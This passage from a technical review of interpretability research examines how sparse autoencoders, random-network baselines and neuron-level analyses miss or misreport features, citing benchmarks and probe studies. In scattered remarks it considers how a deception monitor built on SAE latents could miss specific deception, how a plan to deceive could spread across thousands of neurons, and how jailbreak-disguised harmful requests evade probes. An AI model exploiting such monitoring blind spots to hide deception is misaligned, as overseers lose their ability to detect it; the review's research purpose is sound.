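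Weighting weak and strong signals equally does not solve the problem, because many weak signals are noise. In this network's last layer, all but two dimensions are irrelevant to behaviour. Lampinen and colleagues instead recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible and checking how much of it the known features explain. This is simple for a network with two answers, since the easy feature leaves one entirely unexplained. It is much harder for a language model, particularly if the behaviour appears only in rare circumstances.

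The experiments support the claim that some common analyses pick up simple features more readily than complicated ones of equal importance. The warning about a streetlight effect adds a conjecture, which the experiments did not test, that researchers across the field will therefore neglect the complicated features.

### Planted features and sparse autoencoders

Lampinen and colleagues also predicted that sparse autoencoders would favour high-variance features, because their training rewards accurate reconstruction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a relevant test on artificial activations. Each activation had 100 entries and was the sum of about 20 features from a known list of 3,200 directions. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so both settings matched how the data was made.

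They compared TopK and JumpReLU with two newer designs, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary between samples but keeps the average fixed, while Matryoshka nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they still explained about 67 per cent of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent pointing in nearly the same direction.

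In a more realistic version, the most common features occurred in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, but the others recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most frequent.

An SAE can reconstruct activations reasonably well and still miss most features, partly because some features occur far more often than others. The researchers spaced the frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most frequent 9 per cent of features account for about 59 per cent of all feature occurrences, and the most frequent 43 per cent account for almost 99 per cent. Learning the rest therefore brings little gain, as the formula for a latent's expected gain would suggest.

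This is good evidence of detection bias against rare features, since the planted features differed in frequency but not in typical strength. It does not show that the missed features would matter, because artificial activations produce no behaviour. The test was also unusually crowded, with 20 active features sharing 100 dimensions. When the same researchers trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, they used 80 to 320 active latents in 2,304 dimensions. But crowding cannot be the whole explanation, because TopK did so well when the features were equally common.

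Real features also tend to occur together, unlike these artificial ones. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger benchmark whose features are correlated and form hierarchies. Every feature is still a direction, so the linear representation hypothesis is true by construction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore treat the benchmark as a minimum standard, since an SAE that fails under this condition is unlikely to work on a real model.

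Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on this benchmark. They scored each true feature by its similarity to the nearest latent, with 1 meaning an identical direction. With 100 active latents, TopK averaged 0.83 and the other three averaged 0.38 to 0.50, even though those three explained 84 to 89 per cent of the variance. Three popular designs did poorly, but this does not show that SAEs in general must miss rare features. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* reported much better recovery on artificial data, even for the rarest quarter of features.

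Researchers can use the same kind of data to check the scores they judge SAEs by. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compares 35 trained SAEs with deliberately scrambled ones and with a "perfect oracle" built from 4,096 of the true features. A useful score should rank the oracle above the scrambled versions. The data contain 16,384 features, but each trained SAE has only 4,096 latents, so it has to leave many features out, as SAEs for real models may do.

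### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues looked for the opposite error, reporting something that is not there. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of the randomized versions kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input, while others had random embeddings too.

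The researchers sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had a language model describe what activated each one. The language model then used only the description to judge whether the tokens highlighted in a text were the ones that activated the latent. In many settings, the random models scored about as well as the trained ones. The gap was wider for the smallest models than for the largest.

The test could detect an absence of structure. In a control condition, the researchers replaced each token's embedding with fresh random numbers every time it appeared, so the model could not recognise a repeated token. Scores then fell to about chance.

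A random network can do well because text already has structure. Any given word is absent from most sentences, so a list z of the words and simple properties present in a text is sparse. Suppose the model's input is x = Dz, where D assigns a direction to each property. If a random layer multiplies x by a matrix W, the result is

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The random layer changes the directions but leaves the sparse list z unchanged, so an SAE can find the same properties after the layer as before it. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, but in small simulations Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks preserve this sparse structure and may even strengthen it.

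A latent that responds to the word "Tuesday" in a random network may describe the network's activations correctly, but it becomes a false positive if someone presents it as evidence of what the network learned.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the two kinds of network when they measured how many different tokens activated each latent. Latents from random networks usually responded to one token or a few. In trained networks, latents from later layers responded to a wider range, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. The average description score did not reflect this difference, because it measures how well a short description fits, and a latent that responds to a single token is easy to describe. A researcher who chose between SAEs by this score alone could favour simple latents over abstract ones.

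Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained models than from random ones. They mention two earlier studies in which trained models clearly did better, one on single-layer language models and the other on chess-playing models.

### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues used a different null baseline, in which they kept the trained language model but held parts of the SAE at or near random values. One version froze the decoder directions at random values. Another froze a random encoder, which largely determined in advance what would activate each latent. The third let the decoder directions move, but only while their cosine similarity to their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or above (1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles).

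They compared these versions with fully trained SAEs on several measures. For probing, they picked the single latent that best separated texts with some property, such as positive reviews, from texts without it, and measured how accurately it classified new texts. For editing, they tried to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. The results for BatchTopK in the middle of Gemma 2 2B were:

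| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Descriptions of individual latents scored 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the SAE whose directions stayed near their random starting values. With a random encoder, only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7.

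No single baseline in Korznikov and colleagues' study matches fully trained SAEs on every measure. The version with fixed random directions comes close on probing but is much worse at editing, while the near-random version does well at editing but less well on probing. Their summary says that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, but the headline figures use the best baseline for each measure.

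The near-random version also allows a fair amount of learning. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The researchers correctly calculate that a random starting point has practically no chance of lying close to a given feature, but training can still turn the latent a good part of the way towards that feature. This baseline's success is therefore weaker evidence that learning is unnecessary.

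In 30 comparisons on two language models, fully trained SAEs did significantly better than SAEs with random parts on explained variance in all 30, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. Each comparison used only three training runs, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two kinds perform equally well. Still, the experiment shows that an SAE with random parts can score respectably on tests that researchers use to argue that SAEs have found a model's real features. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of those tests, not as a verdict against SAEs.

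### A statistical test for explanations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a formal test for such comparisons. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B random versions of it, and counts the number k of random versions that score at least as well as the trained one. The p-value is then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 100 random versions, p is about 0.01 if none of them matches the trained network and about 0.08 if seven do. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the researcher would report a finding only in the first case.

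The paper applies the test to probes for the sentiment of film reviews in BERT, an early language model from Google. Probes on every layer did better than guessing, but none significantly beat probes on random versions of BERT. Of the probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only those on the middle layers passed the test.

The other layers may still contain the information. A word such as "awful" reveals a lot about a review before the model processes it, and random layers pass some of that information along. The test measures how much training has added. In a third experiment, probes on a Pythia model predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The trained embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the trained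 model was clearly ahead.

Comparing a tool's results with those from random networks guards against false positives but not omissions. A tool could easily pass this test and still miss most of the features. Three of the SAE designs found fewer than a tenth of the planted features.

More broadly, the paper proposes treating an explanation as a simplified model that should predict the answers to a stated set of questions about a network, including questions about interventions. It recommends that researchers state the questions, the kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured errors. If several explanations fit the evidence equally well, researchers should report all of them.

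A small example shows why the choice of tests matters. Suppose an input X is 0 or 1, two units A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. An explanation that mentions only A predicts every output correctly, and so does one that mentions only B. The two are equally simple, so preferring the simplest explanation does not help. But if a researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the output becomes 1, and the explanation that mentions only B wrongly predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that mentions only A. The researcher can choose these interventions because both units are known in advance. In a large network, finding the right intervention may be as hard as finding the explanation.

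The paper exempts exploratory research, which aims to generate hypotheses, from this framework. However, the bias that Lampinen and colleagues demonstrated can enter during exploration, before researchers have chosen which features to test.

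## What sparse autoencoders leave out of real language models

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so researchers cannot count the ones an SAE misses, although they can in tests with planted features. Instead, they measure how well the SAE's reconstructions can replace the original activations.

### How researchers measure the gap

The simplest measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU. It equals one minus the explained-variance score, which *SharedSAE* (2026) defines in the usual way:

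FVU = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

The sums run over many tokens, x̂ is the reconstructed activation, and x̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and an SAE that returned the average for every token would score 1.

FVU gives equally large errors the same weight, whether or not their directions affect the model's output. Researchers therefore also run the rest of the model on the reconstruction and measure how much worse it predicts text. The model's loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave that token. If the average loss rises by 0.1, p typically falls by about 10 per cent.

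Variance explained and the model's loss can rank SAEs differently. *ReSAE* (2026) compares a new kind of SAE with the ordinary kind on four layers of Pythia 1.4B. The new SAEs explained less variance at every setting, yet the model predicted text better with them when each one worked from the original activation. The best loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the untouched model. In a harder test, where later SAEs received activations that earlier ones had already altered, the new SAEs did better only when they could use many latents at once.

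### Why 97 per cent can be a poor score

Papers often convert the loss into a percentage called loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_average − L_SAE) / (L_average − L_model)

L_model is the loss of the untouched model, L_SAE is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and L_average is the loss when every activation is replaced by the average. Replacing every activation with the average raises the loss so much that the denominator becomes large and almost any reconstruction looks good.

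A made-up example shows how much this can flatter an SAE. Let C be the compute used to train a model, as a fraction of the full amount, and suppose that

L = 1.7 + 0.5 × C^(−0.15)

Real models follow curves of roughly this shape, in which each improvement takes far more compute than the last. Suppose also that replacing the activations with their average raises the loss to 8.2.

| Training compute | Loss | Loss recovered by an SAE that causes this loss |
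|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.20 | 100% |
| 10% | 2.41 | 97% |
| 1% | 2.70 | 92% |

An SAE that recovers 97 per cent of the loss leaves the model predicting text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. This percentage is measured against a baseline that replaces the activations with their average. Some papers replace them with zeros instead, which usually damages the model's predictions more and so raises the score without any improvement in the SAE.

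In 2024, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq argued that many people outside the field thought too highly of SAE reconstructions. He estimated that inserting a leading SAE at a single layer usually made a model predict text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The best result he knew of was one tenth, for an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4. He extrapolated from general scaling curves and found most papers' scores hard to convert into equivalent compute.

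*Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025), which proposes adjusting the language model to suit its SAE, still cites the GPT-4 figure to show how much SAEs degrade performance. More recently, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the rise in loss itself, which is 0.08 to 0.24 across nine open models, so the probability of the correct token typically falls by 8 to 21 per cent. On the made-up curve, the smallest and largest of these rises would be equivalent to training with 37 and 7 per cent of the compute, respectively. Each real model has its own curve, so the newer SAEs could be much better or only slightly better than Bushnaq's estimate.

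A single direction can account for part of the drop in performance. When the researchers let the direction of greatest variance bypass the SAE, the drop shrank by 44 per cent in Qwen 2.5 7B, but by less than 11 per cent in each of the other eight models.

Restating the loss as compute corrects the scale, but the result is still an average over ordinary text. Suppose a process runs on one token in a million, and an SAE fails to capture any of it. Even if the loss on each of those tokens rises by 5, the average rises by only 0.000005. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has preserved a rare process such as a decision to deceive, and a bad score doesn't show that the SAE has missed one.

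### Error that a larger dictionary does not remove

If SAEs only missed features for lack of room, a large enough dictionary would fix the problem. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) suggests otherwise. For SAEs with W latents on one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B, the researchers fitted the curve

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317)

By this formula, increasing the number of latents from 16,000 to a million reduces the unexplained variance from about 31 per cent to 22 per cent. If the trend continues, no number of latents would reduce it below 18.6 per cent.

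The researchers attribute the part of the error that shrinks to absent features, which a larger SAE would learn. They then used a linear function of the original activation to predict the remaining error. Adding this prediction to the reconstruction still left about 12 per cent of the variance unexplained. They call this unexplained part the nonlinear error, and separate out a portion caused by the encoder choosing poor latents for a given activation.

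The nonlinear error does not seem to consist of ordinary features that a larger dictionary would learn. Its size was harder to predict from the activation than the size of the other parts, which the researchers take as a sign that it may contain fewer unlearned features. When they trained new SAEs on each part of the error, the SAE for the nonlinear part reconstructed its target less well and had less interpretable latents than the SAE for the linear part.

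But an SAE is poorly suited to finding what SAEs miss, because it would have trouble with the nonlinear error whether that error were mostly noise or had structure that SAEs handle badly, such as a complicated curve. The experiments show that much of the error differs from what SAEs normally find, but not whether it matters to the model's computation.

### Dictionaries that disagree

Some researchers hoped that SAEs would find a model's canonical features, a unique and complete list of parts that do not break down any further. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE features are complete and whether they break down further in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

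Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs are complete by combining latents from SAEs of different sizes, a technique they call stitching. If adding a latent from a large SAE improves a small SAE's reconstruction, the latent carries information that the small SAE lacked. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, a forum post about the technique, used dictionaries for GPT-2 that ranged from 768 latents to nearly 100,000. Leask and colleagues concluded from the results that SAEs are incomplete.

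To test whether latents break down further, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the decoder directions of another SAE. Latents from the larger SAE often turned out to be combinations of latents from a smaller one. For example, a latent for a particular physicist might combine directions for science, fame and a nationality. Neither SAE need be wrong, but how many features a researcher counts in a model, and whether a concept appears to have its own latent, depend partly on the SAE size the researcher chose. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size to suit the task, and accept that SAEs may still be useful.

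An SAE's latents depend on more than its size. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work in which SAEs trained on the same data learned different features. It also reports that some latents have hidden multiple meanings and some duplicate one another. Rare features vary most between training runs, and they are the features for which safety researchers most need reliable results.

Training several SAEs can help find features that a single run misses. If each run has a 30 per cent chance of learning some rare feature, and the runs are independent, five runs have an 83 per cent chance of finding it at least once. More runs don't help with a feature that the SAE design cannot represent, because every run will miss it.

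### Latents that miss texts on their own subject

Even when an SAE has a latent for a concept, the latent may be inactive in many texts that contain the concept. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) found a way to measure this without relying on the latent's written label, which might be inaccurate.

For each latent, the researchers showed a language model 15 snippets of text that activated it and had the model write ten similar texts. The latent's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activated it. For example, a latent might activate on every snippet about watermelons in the original collection but on only three of ten new sentences about watermelons, for a sensitivity of 0.3.

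The method depends on the new texts being good imitations. Raters who did not know where each text came from compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a latent with snippets that had activated it. They judged 79 per cent of the 62 to be indistinguishable from the snippets, only slightly below the 83 per cent for new texts that had activated the latent.

Most of the latents tested in a million-latent SAE for Gemma 2 2B had good sensitivity. Of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 activated on half the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Tian and colleagues describe this as many interpretable latents with poor sensitivity, but the 82 are only about 6 per cent of the interpretable group.

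The true share may well be higher, because the test could cover only about a fifth of the sampled latents. It excluded any latent that was active too rarely to provide 15 snippets from 2 million tokens, and any that often stayed inactive on shortened versions of its own examples. The test therefore left out most of the rare latents that matter most for the streetlight complaint.

Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, across seven SAE designs. One known cause is feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has a latent for mathematics and another for algebra. Using only the algebra latent on a text about algebra reduces the sparsity penalty, so the mathematics latent stays off, although algebra is mathematics. A general deception latent could likewise stay off for a specific kind of deception that has its own latent, and a monitor that watched only the general latent would miss it. A larger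 dictionary has more room for specific latents, so it could make the problem worse.

### Whether the neurons were tangled to begin with

Researchers accept these losses because they think a model's own neurons are too tangled to read directly. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire challenged this view. If he is right, much of the error described above is avoidable, because studying neurons directly requires no reconstruction.

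A list of every neuron's activation has no reconstruction error, but it may still be incomprehensible. The case for neurons therefore depends on whether people can understand them. Early researchers found many neurons that matched recognisable concepts, but they also found neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things. Much of the field later turned to methods such as SAEs.

The main network studied in early work was InceptionV1, which recognizes images. Its most famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah also found a circuit in which a feature for cars appeared to spread into neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car feature in a combination of neurons, from which a later layer would recover it. This became a standard illustration of superposition.

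Cammarata now thinks they misread it, because no later neuron uses that combination. He says it was the only such circuit he ever saw, and he knows of no other published example. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review report, he thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape found in both cats and cars.

He blames the messy last layer on problems with InceptionV1's architecture, and says weak interpretability tools made the layer look worse. When he trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with ordinary architectural improvements, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several, rather than the mixtures of unrelated concepts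 that superposition would suggest.

Cammarata still finds neurons that respond to several things, but thinks most of them developed in small, sensible steps. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call the combination arbitrary.

### From 1.7 per cent to 90 per cent

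Language models once looked even less readable than InceptionV1. In 2023, about 1.7 per cent of a model's neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure in a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI. The same year, Anthropic researchers scored the interpretability of a small model's neurons on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0. From preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Cammarata now estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

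A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In many current models, a neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its input x, after passing one of them through a function called SiLU:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

SiLU leaves large positive values almost unchanged and reduces strongly negative ones nearly to zero, so the first factor acts as a gate. The second factor can have either sign, so the neuron's activation can be strongly positive on some texts and strongly negative on others, pushing the model's later computation in opposite directions.

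The percentage depends on whether the unit is a pole or a neuron. A neuron that responds to football when positive and tax law when negative counts as two clean poles, because each pole responds mainly to one thing, even though the two are unrelated. If each pole independently had a 90 per cent chance of being clean, both poles would be clean in 81 per cent of neurons.

The models, tools and definitions have all changed since 2023, so the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent does not measure progress in any one of them. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 per cent figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what someone regards as one thing. His example is a neuron for the *Titanic* that seemed to have unrelated functions. It was often detecting that the word "boat" came next, which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text.

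Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, pursue this idea by studying what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two questions on different subjects, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases.

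Whether a "John" neuron has one function or two depends on what the researcher needs to know. For predicting the next word, it has one. A researcher studying what the model represents would also need to know which John it refers to, and can't determine that from the neuron alone.

### How far the neuron results go

Goodfire followed Cammarata's essay with a technical paper on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B: *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). In a mixture-of-experts model like Qwen, a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. The researchers removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations, and the loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had either a single job or one job that affected the model far more than their others. The researchers concede that some neurons mix unrelated things.

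The scale makes this result look better than it is, as it does for SAEs. On the made-up curve above, a 2.9 per cent rise in loss equals losing more than half of the training compute. The comparison still favours neurons, since the removal affected every layer, while researchers often insert an SAE at just one.

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Given a description, another model was 95 per cent accurate at telling passages that activate the neuron from random text. This is a fairly easy test, because even a vague description of a neuron for Colorado rules out most random passages. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate each neuron's strong activations token by token. After a neuron was removed, its simulated activations repaired 73 per cent of the damage that this kind of simulation could repair.

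Other groups have partly confirmed the broad picture. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's neurons describe its computation as sparsely as SAE latents do. But inneratom-ai (2026) objects in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model. The group measured how many neurons are needed per token in each of 23 models to keep the rise in loss at 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

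The second figure matters more to someone trying to interpret a model. Even if all 286,000 of those neurons had clear labels, a researcher would still have to work out what they do together. Cammarata agrees that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. A plan to deceive a user could be spread across thousands of neurons that each do something simple and harmless.

The type of model may also matter. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Lee and Wermter, 2026) found that neurons in the experts of mixture-of-experts models mix fewer concepts than neurons in dense models, which use all their neurons on every token. The gap was wider in models that send each token to a smaller share of their experts. Cammarata's impression is that mixture-of-experts and dense models are about equally readable. inneratom-ai found that in two mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent tidiness came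 from the router sending similar tokens to the same expert. The group has not yet checked this in the model that Goodfire tested, nor has it tested the 90 per cent estimate.

### Which texts the researcher chooses

What a neuron appears to do also depends on the texts used to study it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what text Goodfire used and argues that an explanation is valuable for what it predicts in unfamiliar situations. The post proposes that a description of a neuron should tell us more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would. It suggests trying the method on random gibberish, patterns a model has to learn from the prompt itself, odd tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

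The post calls for experiments but offers no evidence that neurons become harder to read on such texts. The idea is still worth taking seriously. Shone and Dunlap cite work from 2021 in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset, and Goodfire's own paper describes a Colorado neuron with a rare second function involving tornadoes. If a second function accounts for one in every thousand of a neuron's activations, a person who reads 20 random examples has only a 2 per cent chance of seeing it. The neuron will seem to represent only Colorado, which is its main function, but the rare function could be the dangerous one.

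The same objection applies to SAEs, since their latents also depend on the training text. Evidence that neurons' descriptions keep working on unusual text when latents' descriptions do not would favour neurons.

### Replies from other researchers

Several established researchers were unconvinced by the essay. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how leading models work, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it greatly changed the overall outlook. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in a hopeful reading. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that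 Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

Hilton's objection is compatible with most of what Cammarata found. Someone could know what nearly every neuron mainly does and still not know how the model plans a proof or decides to lie.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) suggests that each side may be right about a different part of the model. The residual stream is the list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. It has to carry information for the whole model in limited space, so Linsefors expects something like superposition there. The neurons inside each layer have less need for superposition, and having it in both places would cause too much interference. Researchers train many SAEs on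 the residual stream, so those SAEs could still be needed even if the neurons had no superposition.

### If the field did misread its specimen

If Cammarata's account is right, InceptionV1's architecture made its late layers messy, and the tools of the time made them look worse. Researchers explained the mess as superposition, which gave them a reason to train a second network to untangle the first. By 2024, they were building SAEs with tens of millions of latents and designing new ones to reduce the error left by earlier ones. A false impression of one network would then have helped set the research agenda for years, first through detection bias and later through topic bias.

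On this account, though, researchers moved away from neurons, which were easy to examine, because poor tools made them look uninterpretable. Detection bias can therefore push a field towards elaborate methods as well as keep it with simple ones.

It's too early to conclude that this happened. Language models' neurons also looked unreadable in 2023, and those models had a very different architecture from InceptionV1, so the field was not relying on a single model. But researchers examined them with tools from the same period. Applying today's methods to the 2023 models would help separate the two explanations. If their neurons now look readable, the old tools were most of the problem. If they still look unreadable, models have changed since then, and SAEs may have been a reasonable choice for the models researchers had. Cammarata has done something similar with InceptionV1. When he retrained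 the original architecture, its late layers were still messy, but the least readable neurons he followed had spread into neighbouring concepts instead of arbitrary ones.

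## Task tests against simpler methods

Researchers can check whether an SAE helps with a task that has its own measure of success, as well as measuring how well it reconstructs activations. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, looked for tasks they could describe without mentioning interpretability, such as recognising harmful requests. They reasoned that if SAEs will eventually help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already make something new possible.

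Simpler methods provide the baseline for judging an interpretability tool's performance on a task. For example, an SAE that recognises 95 per cent of harmful requests is less impressive if an ordinary linear probe recognises 99 per cent.

It would be evidence of a streetlight effect if an SAE did well on concepts that are easy to describe and badly on others that matter just as much. Losing to a simpler method is not enough evidence, because the SAE could be mediocre at everything.

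### A hundred and thirteen classification tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B and trained probes on the activation at the last token. Their SAE probes first converted the activation into latents, kept the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes, and fitted a linear probe to them. They expected this to help when data are scarce or messy, because a probe built from a few meaningful concepts is less likely to learn coincidences in the training examples.

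Each probe's score was its AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random example with the property above a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1.

The researchers simulated a practitioner who picks the best of several methods on one set of data and then uses it on another, because trying many SAE probes and reporting the best test score would have overstated the SAEs' performance. They ran this first with five ordinary methods, then again with SAE probes added. With plenty of data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding candidates can lower performance because a worse method may score best on the first set of data by luck.

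On average, SAE probes brought no improvement under any of the four harder conditions either. The researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5 per cent, flipped up to half of the labels at random, and tested probes on texts unlike those in training.

A latent described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 at recognising the phrase in English sentences but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. SAEs can learn latents that respond to one concept in several languages, as Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet, but the label did not include the fact that this latent was limited to some languages. A living room is easy to describe, so this failure came from poor sensitivity rather than a preference for simple concepts.

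Anthropic researchers had earlier reported that SAE probes had a slight advantage when they used each latent's highest activity anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues copied this approach, the win rate of their SAE probes rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent, but the competing probes still used only the last token. When they added ordinary probes that learn which tokens to use, the win rate fell to 8.7 per cent. In a forum post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they describe this as part of a pattern in which promising SAE results kept disappearing when they looked hard for a strong alternative.

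Other groups have reported better results. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, argues that the findings do not necessarily conflict, because the studies combine tokens, select latents and train classifiers differently. A fair comparison would keep the model, layer, data and tuning effort the same and vary only those choices.

### Recognising harmful requests

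Smith and colleagues trained probes to recognise harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They also made some harmless requests look dangerous, for example by asking only how many words a harmful text contains. The final test used jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training.

An ordinary linear probe reached an AUC of 0.999 on this test. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data. Probes that used about 20 latents could fit it, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar disguises, and the team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

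The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. This made almost no difference on familiar data, but it lowered the AUC by 0.048 on the final test, which means the chance of ranking a harmless request above a harmful one rose from about one in a thousand to about one in twenty. The SAE seems to have discarded information that mattered mainly in new situations.

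This looks more like detection bias than the living-room case does, but the team lists other explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do poorly. The SAE may also have learned misleading cues as well as it learned the real ones, so that nothing would lead a probe to favor the real ones. The result would reflect a blind spot only if the SAE had missed a relevant concept or learned it badly.

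Harmful intent in a request is also a property of the user, not of the model. For the model's own behaviour, Smith and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, in which linear probes detected deception better than SAE probes. Critics of the field's favourite tools usually mean linear probes as well as SAEs, so these results count against SAEs but in favour of linear probes. However, a probe used only as an alarm reveals little about how the model works, so its success may also mean that some safety tasks need less interpretability than researchers thought.

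Other groups had found similar problems with SAEs, and the DeepMind team decided to put less work into improving them, as part of a wider change of strategy. The team suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs, though it did not call them useless.

### Steering towards a concept

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering models towards them, using two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from the automatic labels of existing SAE latents, so the SAE should have had a latent for every concept. Another language model wrote the training examples for the methods that needed them.

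In the steering test, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while the researchers pushed it towards an unrelated concept. A judge model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and writing fluently (F). The overall score was

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A response with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any count makes the whole score zero. The averages were:

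| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen from examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
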